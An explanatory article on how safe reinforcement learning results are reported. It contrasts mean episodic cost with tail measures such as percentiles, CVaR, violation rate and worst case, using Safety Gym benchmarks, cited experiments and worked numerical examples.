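# Worst-case and percentile reporting in safe reinforcement learning

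## How safe reinforcement learning is trained and measured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Safe reinforcement learning deals with agents that must also avoid doing harm, such as a robot that has to cross a room without hitting anyone. Usually, the agent receives a cost, separate from its reward, whenever it does something unsafe, and the designer sets a budget, the largest cost the task allows. Researchers then judge an algorithm by how much reward its agents collect and whether their cost stays within the budget. Both figures are normally averages. Because an average can look acceptable even when a few trials go badly wrong, some papers also report figures for the worst outcomes, such as a high percentile of cost or the worst trial observed. How to interpret those figures depends on how the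 data were produced.

### A navigation task with hazards

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks that keep reward and cost separate. In its Goal task, a simple robot called Point, which can turn and drive forwards or backwards, has to reach a marked spot on a flat floor. Circular hazards are scattered across the floor, and the robot can drive straight through them.

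At every time step, the agent reads the robot's sensors and picks an action using a rule called the policy. It receives reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears somewhere else. Each step inside a hazard adds a cost of 1. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the simulator shuffles the layout before the next one begins. The sum of the rewards in one episode is the return, and the sum of the costs is the episodic cost. Ray and colleagues set the budget at 25, which allows the robot to be in a hazard for 25 of its 1,000 steps, or 2.5%. The experimenter chooses this number rather than deriving it from a measurement of harm.

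Return and cost trade off against each other. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark that runs tasks of this kind on graphics processors (GPUs), shows the paths of two Point robots over one episode each. The robot trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that ignores cost, cut through the hazards and reached 33 goals. The robot trained with CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever the estimated cost is above the budget, went round most of the hazards and reached 31. These single episodes illustrate the trade-off but are too few to measure it.

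### The constrained problem

A designer could fold everything into one number by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each unsafe step. Ray and colleagues argue against this, because nobody can work out before training which size of penalty corresponds to the level of safety they want. If the penalty is too small the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe the agent may learn nothing at all. They proposed that the field state safety as a constraint instead. Write R for the return of an episode, C for its episodic cost and d for the budget. The problem is then to find the policy that solves

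maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d.

E[·] is the expected value, the average that the policy would approach over an endless series of episodes. R and C vary between episodes even when the policy is fixed, because the layout changes, the policy may choose some actions at random, and the simulated world may have randomness of its own. The constraint limits only the mean of C's distribution. Other constraints are possible, such as on the probability of exceeding a limit or on CVaR (the average over a stated worst fraction of episodes), but Tomilin and colleagues describe the bound on expected cost as the most widely adopted. The setting is formally called a constrained Markov decision process.

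Many algorithms solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, an adjustable weight on cost. Training updates the policy to increase E[R] − λ(E[C] − d) and updates λ to decrease it. If the average cost E[C] is 40 and the budget d is 25, the bracket is +15, so λ rises and each unit of cost reduces the policy's objective by more. Once the average has fallen to 20, the bracket is −5 and λ falls back towards zero. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this update depends only on the gap between the mean cost and the budget, so two policies with the same mean change λ equally, however differently their costs are spread over episodes. They add that with neural networks the method does not guarantee even the constraint on the mean.

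Algorithms often train on slightly different quantities from the ones papers report. Training uses discounted sums, in which later steps count for less, while the reported return and cost are plain totals over the episode. Tetteh and Fleming evaluate on plain totals, as do Tomilin and colleagues.

### From algorithm to table

Researchers go through several stages to get from an algorithm to a table entry such as "cost 19". They first carry out a training run, in which the agent starts from scratch, practises for millions of steps, and ends up with one policy. They then repeat the run with a different seed, the number that starts the random generator, and get another policy. Papers often write "five seeds" to mean five training runs.

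After training, the researcher freezes each policy and runs it for a number of evaluation episodes without further learning. Many researchers also switch off the random exploration that the agent needed during training. Gronauer (2022) did this in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, a similar suite on a different physics engine, and so did Tetteh and Fleming, who had each final policy take its average action instead of a random draw around it. An evaluation cost therefore describes the trained policy and excludes anything that happened during training.

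Researchers compute summary statistics only after training and evaluation. With n runs and m evaluation episodes per run, the raw data form an n × m grid of episodic costs, where row i holds the costs of the policy from run i. Tetteh and Fleming used m = 100 and had one to four runs for each combination of algorithm and task. They computed a mean return, a mean cost and a tail figure for each run, then averaged each statistic over the runs. Each number in the finished table therefore summarizes up to 400 episodes from at most four policies.

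Researchers tend to evaluate many episodes but few training runs, because an episode takes much less computation than a run. In Safety Gym, a Point robot trains for 10 million steps, the equivalent of 10,000 episodes, so a hundred evaluation episodes take about one per cent of the simulation that another run would need. Some researchers train only once, or at least do not mention more runs. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning for cybersecurity, found no discussion of multiple runs in 38 of 66 papers. It warns that a single policy may be an outlier, and that a reader may mistake luck for a property of the algorithm.

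### Why identical settings give different policies

The warning would matter little if every run of an algorithm ended in the same place. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took the causes apart one at a time. They built a version of deep Q-learning, an algorithm known for playing Atari games, in which they controlled every source of randomness, and confirmed that five runs on the game Breakout gave exactly the same learning curve. Then they freed one source at a time and trained five networks in each condition. At the end of training the standard deviation of the score, as a share of its mean, was:

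| Source left free | Relative spread of final score |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Random initial weights of the network | 44% |
| Randomness in the game | 38% |
| Random exploration by the agent | 17% |
| Rounding differences on the GPU | 12% |
| Random choice of stored experience to learn from | 7% |

Five networks per condition are too few to rank the sources reliably. Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish a difference between the effects of initial weights and of exploration, and scoring each run at its best point instead of its end triples the last figure to 21%. The finding that every source matters is firmer. The mechanism is that an agent learns from data its own behaviour generates, so one different action changes its experience, which changes the network's update and leads to more different actions. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect, and the spread in their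 curves grows during training.

In *GzDRL*, Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026) trained a policy to hover a simulated drone, keeping the environment's seed and the evaluation episodes fixed. Five training runs with the same learning seed produced identical networks, each with a return of 18.43. Five runs with different learning seeds gave a mean return of 18.08 with a standard deviation of 1.27, a spread that comes from the randomness of learning alone.

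Runs with the same seed can still differ because of the hardware. GPUs add long lists of numbers in parallel, and *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025) reports that the order of addition can change between runs. This changes the rounding in the last digits, so a repeat with the same seed may end differently. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes the same problem in IsaacGym, a widely used GPU simulator. The size of the effect seems to depend on the software. In *GPUSimBench*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested seven GPU simulators, found substantial variation between runs under identical starting conditions, and sorted this variation into four regimes. But for MJX, the physics engine underneath CRAX, the reported spread in the distance between simulated and real outcomes was 0.000.

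The random seed alone can determine whether a training run succeeds or fails. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on a task in which the agent must swing a pendulum upright, changing only the seed. About 30% of the runs failed.

### What papers have reported, from 2019 to 2026

Along with the Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues recommended reporting three measures: the final policy's average return, whether its average cost meets the constraint, and regret over training. They measured regret by the cost rate, which is the sum of all costs since training began divided by the number of steps taken. A budget of 25 over 1,000 steps corresponds to a cost rate of 0.025. They included regret because a robot learning in the real world can do damage during training that a safe final policy does not undo. They acknowledged that a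 run alternating between very safe and very unsafe phases can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

Their comparison rule ranks any agent that breaks the constraint below every agent that meets it. Among agents that meet it, one beats another if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. Their own results averaged 18 environments with three seeds each and were scaled so that unconstrained PPO scored 1 on every measure. CPO, an algorithm that solves for the constraint afresh at each update, had a return of 0.78 and a constraint violation of 0.59. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a return of only 0.24 but a violation of 0.026, so it ranks above CPO under the rule.

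Not all later benchmarks kept the third measure. Gronauer judged safety only at the end of training, reasoning that an agent trained in simulation can break things there without real damage and needs a safe policy only when it moves to a real machine. He averaged results over four seeds per algorithm and ranked by return only the algorithms whose average cost was within the limit.

CRAX is a fair example of a careful report from 2026. Tomilin and colleagues train each algorithm with ten seeds for 500 million steps, evaluate the final policy over 128 episodes, and report average return and average cost, with error bars for the variation between seeds. A policy counts as safe if its average cost is below the budget of 25. A summary table covers 24 tasks, made up of eight environments at three levels of difficulty. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier was safe in 96% of the tasks but had the highest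 return among the safe algorithms in only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the budget, was safe in 71% and had the highest return in eight. These percentages are the share of tasks on which average cost was within budget, and the share of episodes within budget could be quite different.

CRAX also reports violations during training, though in an appendix and with a different definition. Tomilin and colleagues evaluate the policy's cost at successive points in training, keep only the part above the budget, and average it over training as a fraction of the budget. A value of 0.5 means an average overshoot of half the budget. Ray and colleagues had counted all cost, including cost within the budget, because every unsafe step carries risk. The newer measure still detects violations that final scores miss. On a task where a humanoid must run below a speed limit, three of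 the four constrained algorithms compared exceeded the budget during training, but all four met it at the end.

### Percentiles

None of these measures describes how cost varies between the episodes of one policy. For that one needs the individual episodic costs, sorted. Take ten evaluation episodes with these invented costs:

0, 0, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 24, 40, 90

The mean is 20. A percentile is a value at or below which a stated percentage of the outcomes fall. For a short list, it can be defined exactly as the smallest entry with at least that percentage of the entries at or below it. Five of the ten costs are at or below 8, so the 50th percentile, or median, is 8. Nine of the ten are at or below 40, so the 90th percentile is 40. A percentile is also called a quantile or value at risk. Software often interpolates between neighbouring entries instead, and a common default would give 10 for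 the median here and 45 for the 90th percentile. The choice of method rarely matters with thousands of episodes, but with ten it changes the result by several units of cost.

Researchers concerned with safety look at the 90th or 95th percentile of cost, because high cost is bad, and at the 10th or 5th percentile of return, because low return is bad. If the same ten episodes had returns of 6, 14, 19, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 and 27, the 10th percentile would be 6, a poor episode, and the 90th would be 26, a good one. The episodes may rank differently by cost and by return. For example, a robot that hurries through the hazards may collect its highest return in the episode with a cost of 90.

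## Why average cost is not enough

The ten invented episodes above had a mean cost of 20, within the budget of 25, but two of them exceeded the budget, one with a cost of 90. Whether those two episodes matter depends on what the cost represents. The argument for reporting the tail, the bad end of the distribution, starts with harms that an average summarizes poorly.

### The argument for looking at the tail

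Later success does not undo some harms. If a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's leg on one trip, a hundred careful trips afterwards do not heal the leg. But in an average, low costs in many episodes offset a high cost in one.

A limit d on the mean cost permits severe episodes if they are rare enough. Suppose a policy has a cost of K in a share p of its episodes and no cost in the rest. Its mean cost is pK, so it meets the constraint whenever pK ≤ d. If d is 25, one episode in forty may have a cost of 1,000, which in the Goal task means the robot spent the whole episode inside a hazard.

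Tetteh and Fleming give a milder example. A policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, less than half the budget of 25, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 100, four times the budget. A policy with a cost of 10 in every episode never exceeds the budget, yet a table of mean costs would show the same value for both.

Anyone who claims that a policy is safe in individual episodes therefore needs information about the tail of the cost distribution. Some papers that constrain the mean acknowledge this. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that its constraint does not guarantee that every episode stays within budget. The paper also proves that its constraint holds "with high probability", but that probability concerns the randomness of learning, and the constraint still limits only expected cost.

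The mean does restrict the tail, though loosely. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), which describes a training method that responds to the tail, splits the mean into two parts. For the worst tenth, the split is

mean cost = 0.1 × (average of the worst tenth) + 0.9 × (average of the rest).

Since costs are never negative, the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes can be at most ten times the mean, so a mean of 25 allows it to reach 250. It also can't be lower than the mean, so holding it to the same budget is a stricter test. When a paper reports both averages, a reader can calculate the average cost of the other nine-tenths of episodes.

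### An early statement in safe reinforcement learning

Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) argued in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* that expected cost is risk-neutral, while many applications have to guard against rare events with serious consequences. They tested their algorithms on a stopping problem and on choosing advertisements. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021) applied the same argument to simulated robots in Safety Gym in *WCSAC*.

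Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC) builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that encourages an agent to keep its actions varied while it learns. Adding a Lagrange multiplier for mean cost to SAC gives SAC-Lagrangian, which Yang and colleagues criticised. They argued that a policy with a mean cost below the limit can still have a large chance of exceeding it. If two policies both meet the constraint, SAC-Lagrangian favours the one with the higher return, even if its costs vary much more.

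They illustrated this with a two-step task. At each step the agent can move, for a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or stay put, for no reward and no cost. The cost limit is 1.95 per episode. A policy that moves with probability 0.9 at each step has an expected cost of 1.8, so it satisfies a constraint on expected cost. But it moves twice, at a cost of 2, with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so it breaks the limit in 81% of episodes. The example is slightly unfair, because the excess is only 0.05. It shows that violations can be frequent under a mean constraint, while the 90-and-10 example shows that they can be severe.

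WCSAC estimates the mean and variance of future cost, treats the distribution as a bell curve, and applies the multiplier to the average of a chosen worst share of it. Yang and colleagues compared it with other algorithms on a small map with fixed hazards and a limit of 15. They trained each algorithm three times, ran each policy for 100 episodes, and pooled the 300 results:

| Algorithm | Mean cost | Average of worst tenth | Mean return |
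|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no constraint | 21.7 | 56.5 | 0.97 |
| CPO | 16.3 | 58.3 | 0.84 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst 90% | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst half | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| WCSAC, limit on worst tenth | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lagrangian's results are close to the 90-and-10 example. By the formula above, the worst 30 episodes account for 14.18 of its mean cost of 14.3, and the other 270 had almost no cost. Its mean cost was lower than plain SAC's (14.3 versus 21.7), but the average cost of its worst tenth of episodes was higher (141.8 versus 56.5). A reader who saw only the mean costs would have concluded that safety had improved.

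With three training runs, it is hard to know how typical this is. The episodes are pooled, so a single bad policy could have produced most of the worst 30. The table does suggest that controlling the tail lowers return. Only the strictest version of WCSAC kept its worst tenth within the limit of 15, and it had the lowest return of the six. Every algorithm learned to reach the goal, but the task deducted 0.2 per step, so a policy that took long detours around the hazards had a lower return.

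### Tail costs on standard tasks

Yang and colleagues evaluated their final policies on one small map. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming checked how large the tail is for common algorithms on common tasks. They tested five algorithms that constrain mean cost: PPO-Lagrangian, SAC-Lagrangian, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian (which limits how far each update may change the policy) and FOCOPS (which needs only first-order gradients). They used three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, an extension of Safety Gym: PointGoal1, a version of the Goal task described earlier; PointGoal2, a harder version; and PointButton1, in which the robot has to press the correct button.

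Each entry averages one to four runs of 100 episodes, and the budget is 25. Only PointGoal1 has results for all five algorithms. The last column below is calculated from the formula above and does not appear in their paper.

| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Worst tenth | Other nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 40 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 40 |
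| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 43 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 36 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 58 |
| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 6 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 68 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 49 |

Across the nine entries, cost in the worst tenth of episodes is 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. But eight of the entries also exceed the budget on mean cost, so a table of means would already have shown them to be unsafe. In seven of those eight, the other nine-tenths of episodes also average more than 25, so the high costs are not limited to the tail.

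CPO on PointGoal1 is the clearest example of an acceptable mean cost hiding a bad tail. Its mean is 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averages 139 and the rest average about 6. It also has a return of 2.9, against about 25 for the three best algorithms, so it had largely stopped doing the task. The same thing happened in a later comparison on PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal. SAC-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 8 and a worst-tenth average of 76, and OQ-SAC, a method Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, had 20 and 204. Both had returns of about zero. These three are the only navigation entries in the two comparisons with an acceptable mean, and none is a policy that anyone would want to deploy.

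The multiples of the budget also depend on the limit chosen. Researchers set 25 as a limit on average cost, and Tetteh and Fleming applied the same number to the worst tenth. If the limit for a bad episode were 100, the multiples would run from 1.1 to 4.6, so every entry would still fail, but by less.

Tetteh and Fleming then tested four stronger kinds of constraint on PointGoal1 to reduce cost in the worst episodes. The first optimized reward only in states from which the agent was predicted to stay safe. The second added the remaining budget to the agent's input. The third adjusted the multiplier using the worst recent episodes, and the fourth estimated the distribution of future cost for each action. They evaluated 17 configurations, including one without constraints, and none kept cost in the worst tenth of episodes within budget. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but cost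 in the worst tenth stayed above about 130. Reducing activity evidently does not remove the bad episodes, perhaps because a robot that stops inside a hazard continues to accumulate cost. Plots of 40 episodes from one policy per task are consistent with this explanation, as cost in the worst navigation episodes built up over much of the episode.

The results for locomotion were much better. In these tasks a simulated body has to run or hop, and each step above a speed limit costs 1. OQ-SAC, which penalises the tail, kept the worst tenth within budget in every run on three of the four tasks, with averages of 0 on HalfCheetah, 0.9 on Ant and 1.0 on Hopper. SAC-Lagrangian, which constrains only the mean, did so on Ant and Walker2d. Its worst tenth on HalfCheetah was 597, but when Tetteh and Fleming retrained it once with a mean budget of 10 instead of 25, the worst tenth came within 25. A single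 run on Hopper with a mean budget of 5 also brought the worst tenth within 25. So although the tail should be measured, an algorithm does not always have to train on it, because a lower limit on the mean is sometimes enough.

At least one method succeeded on every locomotion task and none succeeded on any navigation task, probably because a running robot can stay under the speed limit and still collect most of its reward. All 200 episodes of one OQ-SAC policy on HalfCheetah were within budget, with a median return of 2,931, but only 7% of episodes were within budget on PointButton1. Tetteh and Fleming are cautious about this explanation because anything else that differs between locomotion and navigation tasks could be responsible.

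They also varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, with one training run for each setting. With two hazards, 94 of 100 episodes were within budget, but the worst ten had an average cost of 116. The six episodes over budget must therefore have averaged at least 177. This policy had a return of −0.4, so it too failed at the task.

### Why papers also report low returns

An agent can fail without breaking a safety constraint, for example by falling over or never finding the goal. In a task with no separate cost, a low return may be the only sign of such a failure, so some papers report a low percentile of return alongside the average.

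In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained a simulated one-legged robot to keep hopping even if its weight, joints or the floor differed from what its designers expected. Each training iteration simulated 240 episodes, each with a robot whose properties were drawn at random. One version of the algorithm learned from all the episodes, and another, after a warm-up, learned only from the worst tenth. They then tested the policies on a range of robots and used the 10th percentile of return as a stand-in for the worst case.

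The policy trained on all episodes had a mean return of 3,224 and a 10th percentile of 1,354. The policy trained on the worst tenth had a mean of 3,063 and a 10th percentile of 2,848. Rajeswaran and colleagues note that a return above 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping for the whole episode without a fall. By that measure, the first policy fell in more than a quarter of its tests (its 25th percentile was 1,928), and the second fell in between 5% and 10%. A comparison of means alone would favour the first policy by 5%, even though it was less reliable.

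A low return may also mean that training went wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) observed that only a small fraction of runs on hard tasks such as Walker2D produce a stable walk. To address this, they trained the robot against an adversary that pushes it. They trained 50 policies per task and plotted all their final rewards from worst to best.

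On two of the tasks, the best runs differed little between the two methods. On Hopper, the best policy had a return of 3,614 with the standard algorithm and 3,590 with the adversary, and on Swimmer the returns were 358 and 354. But the plots of all 50 runs showed better results with the adversary on both tasks. This matters to someone who can train only once and must use the resulting policy.

Neither kind of failure is necessarily unsafe. A robot that stands still outside every hazard has a low return and no cost. A low percentile of return therefore measures reliability, and a reader still needs the cost figures to judge safety.

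### When the mean is the right measure

The case for reporting tail costs depends on harms that good episodes cannot offset, but many harms can be offset. Suppose a warehouse robot occasionally scuffs a box and each scuff costs €20 to repair. Over 10,000 trips, the owner pays roughly 10,000 times the average cost per trip, and it matters little whether the scuffs are spread evenly or come in bunches. For harms that add up and can be repaired, the owner should care about expected cost.

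Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit money to cover future damage. An agency indifferent to risk would ask for the expected cost, and an extremely cautious one would ask for the worst possible cost. They consider the expected cost reasonable when the cost distribution is known not to have a long tail. They also warn against too much caution, because an autonomous car whose only goal was to avoid crashing would never leave the garage.

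Their condition, however, concerns the tail, so someone has to look at the distribution before deciding that the mean is enough. Even a reader who ends up relying on the mean therefore benefits from a paper that reports both the mean and the tail. The warehouse calculation also assumes that one owner bears the cost of many episodes. Majumdar and Pavone ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that the average behaviour of her car is not to crash. She is in one car on one trip, so the fleet's good average does not compensate her if that car crashes.

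The tail also matters when costs are financial, since a single large loss can exceed what the owner can pay. Banks face this problem, and Majumdar and Pavone point out that in 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, changed its market risk guidelines from a percentile of losses to CVaR, which also accounts for the size of losses beyond that percentile.

The mean is therefore a good summary of frequent, minor, repairable damage, but a poor one of injuries or any loss too large for the affected party to absorb.

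### Whether a cost of 100 is a hundred times as bad

Cost can also misrepresent harm, because these benchmarks usually count unsafe time steps, and a step far over a speed limit counts the same as one just over it. An episode with a cost of 100 is therefore not necessarily a hundred times as harmful as one with a cost of 1. A robot that hits someone at full speed may record only one unsafe step, while a robot that idles at the edge of a hazard may record hundreds.

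Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, also argue that a sum of costs cannot distinguish a few severe events from many mild ones. They show two paths with similar total costs, one with eight unsafe steps in a row and the other with at most three in a row. They consider one long violation more harmful than several brief ones, so they propose measuring the longest unbroken stretch of unsafe steps as a share of the episode's length. They use this measure to compare algorithms during training. Their judgement that longer stretches do more harm is plausible for a robot overheating in a fire but less so for a collision.

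This is a serious problem for anyone who treats cost as a measure of harm, but it is no reason to prefer the mean, which adds up the same time steps. If anything, the problem affects the mean more than a percentile. As long as more unsafe steps are always worse, the episode at the 90th percentile stays the same however much harm one assigns to each level of cost. But how a policy ranks by its mean, or by the average of its worst tenth of episodes, can depend on how quickly harm grows with cost.

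Majumdar and Pavone propose expressing costs in money from the outset, so that a cost of 100 has a definite meaning. They warn that the alternative, adjusting the cost by hand until severe events count for more, easily becomes "cost function hacking" and can make the robot behave irrationally. Safety-Gymnasium does neither, so its costs are best read literally. CPO's worst tenth on PointGoal1 averaged 139 violations per 1,000-step episode, against a budget of 25. How much damage that represents depends on what the hazards would be in a real room.

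## Percentile, CVaR, violation rate and worst case

A researcher could also have used the episodes behind CPO's figure of 139 to compute a 90th percentile, the share of episodes above budget or the single highest cost. Papers call several of these the "worst case", although the choice of measure can change which of two policies ranks higher.

### Definitions

Each quantity describes the distribution of episodic cost C under one fixed policy. Write F(z) for the probability that C is at most z. The percentile at level p, here q(p), is

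q(p) = the smallest z with F(z) ≥ p.

The 95th percentile is the lowest limit that at least 95% of episodes stay within. Chow and colleagues define value at risk this way, and for a list of observed costs their definition gives the counting rule applied earlier to ten episodes. *Expected Shortfall*, a paper on financial risk, describes the same number as the minimum loss in the worst 5% of cases.

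CVaR with tail fraction α averages all the percentiles from the cut upwards:

CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1.

Tetteh and Fleming use this form with α = 0.1, which for 100 episodes is the average of the ten highest costs. If the fraction does not cover a whole number of episodes, the last one gets a partial weight. For example, the worst 15% of the ten invented costs from earlier is one and a half episodes, so the CVaR is (90 + 0.5 × 40)/1.5 = 73.3.

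The violation rate is P(C > d), the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds the budget d. The 95th percentile is at most 25 exactly when the violation rate for a budget of 25 is at most 5%, because both statements mean F(25) ≥ 0.95. Some papers also count episodes that only reach the budget, using C ≥ d instead. Chow and colleagues do this, as do Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. When cost is a whole number of time steps and the budget is 25, an episode with a cost of exactly 25 is a violation only under the C ≥ d definition.

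The worst case is the least upper bound of the possible costs, meaning the smallest b with P(C ≤ b) = 1. In the Goal task it is at most 1,000, one for each step. The highest cost in a sample may be well below the worst case. The policy in the 90-and-10 example has a worst case of 100 if 0 and 100 are its only possible costs, but if they are just the costs seen in 100 episodes, the worst case could be anything from 100 to 1,000.

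CVaR equals the mean when α = 1 and approaches the worst case as α shrinks towards zero.

| Quantity | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | What cost do at least 95% of episodes stay within? | How bad the other 5% are |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | What do the worst 5% of episodes cost on average? | How cost varies within that 5%, and everything outside it |
| Violation rate | How often does an episode exceed the budget? | By how much |
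| Worst case | How high can the cost go? | How likely that is |

### Severity beyond the cut

Suppose that of 100 episodes, 94 have a cost of 10, five have a cost of 40 and one has a cost of 100. Now make the worst 1% ten times as bad, so that the last episode has a cost of 1,000:

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| 95th percentile | 40 | 40 |
| Violation rate (budget 25) | 6% | 6% |
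| CVaR of the worst 5% | 52 | 232 |
| Highest observed cost | 100 | 1,000 |

The mean stays within budget, and the percentile and violation rate do not change. A paper that reported only these three metrics would make the two policies look almost equally safe.

Yang and colleagues found a milder version of this in their experiments with WCSAC. Besides the averages given earlier, they plotted the proportion of test episodes that exceeded the budget. The least cautious version of WCSAC exceeded it about as often as SAC-Lagrangian, even though SAC-Lagrangian's worst tenth of episodes had more than four times the cost of WCSAC's.

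CVaR can also be the same for policies whose costs differ within the tail, because it averages those costs. For example, one policy might have a cost of 100 in ten of 100 episodes, and another a cost of 1,000 in one of 100, with no cost in the remaining episodes. Both have a mean cost of 10 and an average cost of 100 over the worst tenth of episodes, but their violation rates are 10% and 1%. Someone who considers one catastrophe worse than ten moderate accidents needs a smaller tail fraction, or the highest cost, to tell these policies apart.

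Leaving out severity does no harm when severity does not vary. Chow and colleagues consider value at risk particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a robot colliding with an obstacle. If all such collisions are about equally bad, only their frequency matters, and the violation rate measures it directly.

### The minimisation formula

There is a second way to write CVaR, which Chow and colleagues credit to Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), whose paper was about reducing the risk of large losses in a portfolio:

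CVaR_α(C) = min over ν of { ν + (1/α) E[(C − ν)⁺] }.

Here ν is a trial cutoff, and (C − ν)⁺ is the amount by which cost exceeds ν, or zero if it does not. For the first set of 100 episodes above, α = 0.05 gives 1/α = 20. If ν is 30, five episodes exceed it by 10 and one by 70, so the average excess over all 100 episodes is 1.2 and the expression in braces equals 30 + 20 × 1.2 = 54. At ν = 40 it equals 40 + 20 × 0.6 = 52, and at ν = 50 it equals 50 + 20 × 0.5 = 60. The minimum is 52, the average of the worst five episodes, and it occurs at ν = 40, the 95th percentile.

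The formula is useful in training because it doesn't require knowing the percentile beforehand. An algorithm can start with any ν and adjust it in small steps while it adjusts the policy.

With the 90-and-10 data and α = 0.1, the average excess over any ν between 0 and 100 is 0.1 × (100 − ν), so the formula gives ν + (100 − ν) = 100. CVaR is therefore 100, and every ν from 0 to 100 reaches the minimum. The data determine the average of the worst 10% but not a unique 90th percentile.

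### A 90th percentile of 0, 10 or 100

The 90th percentile of the 90-and-10 data is 0 under the definition above, because exactly 90% of the episodes have no cost and F(0) therefore just reaches 0.9. The 91st percentile is 100, which is four times the budget. A researcher who reports the 90th percentile instead of the 91st can thus describe the tail of this policy as harmless.

Most researchers would get neither number for the 90th percentile, because they would use a standard software function and it would return 10. Hyndman and Fan (1996) compared nine rules for percentiles in *Sample Quantiles in Statistical Packages*. The one that NumPy and R use by default sorts the n costs as C₁ ≤ C₂ ≤ … ≤ Cₙ and computes a position

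h = (n − 1)p + 1.

If h is a whole number, the percentile is the cost at that position. Otherwise the rule draws a straight line between the two neighbouring costs. If k is the whole part of h, the result is

C_k + (h − k)(C_{k+1} − C_k).

With n = 100 and p = 0.9, h is 90.1. The 90th cost is 0 and the 91st is 100, so the result is a tenth of the way from 0 to 100. Other rules in the comparison use the same straight line but a different position:

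| Rule | Position | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest cost with at least 90% at or below it | 90 | 0 |
| Default in NumPy and R: (n − 1)p + 1 | 90.1 | 10 |
| Hyndman and Fan's recommendation: (n + ⅓)p + ⅓ | 90.63 | 63 |
| Used in Minitab and SPSS: (n + 1)p | 90.9 | 90 |

No episode had a cost of 10, 63 or 90. These values come from interpolating across a gap in the data, and none describes the policy better than the others. The gap is extreme here, but costs in safe reinforcement learning tend to cluster at zero with a few large values, so a percentile near the edge of the cluster can depend heavily on the interpolation rule.

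CVaR avoids this problem if the researcher averages exactly the worst α fraction of episodes, but not if they use the common shortcut of averaging all costs at or above the percentile. Yang and colleagues use the shortcut as their definition, E[C | C ≥ q(1 − α)]. For the 90-and-10 data with α = 0.1, the percentile is 0, so the shortcut averages every episode and gives 10, the ordinary mean. Averaging only the costs strictly above the percentile gives the right answer here but not in every case. If 95 episodes have no cost and five have a cost of 100, the 90th percentile is 0 and the costs above it average 100, while the worst ten episodes average 50.

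The shortcut is exact when the distribution is continuous. *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (its name for CVaR) warns that the shortcut can fail when the distribution has jumps, as the empirical distribution of any finite sample does. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* derives properties of CVaR that also hold for distributions with jumps. Yang and colleagues' test results are unaffected because they averaged the highest 300α of their 300 episodes.

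### Adding up costs from several sources

In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, the cost of a time step is the sum of the costs from each kind of violation the task counts. A designer might measure the risk from each kind separately and add the results to get an upper bound on the total risk. This method is valid only if the risk measure is subadditive, meaning that the risk of a sum is never more than the sum of the risks.

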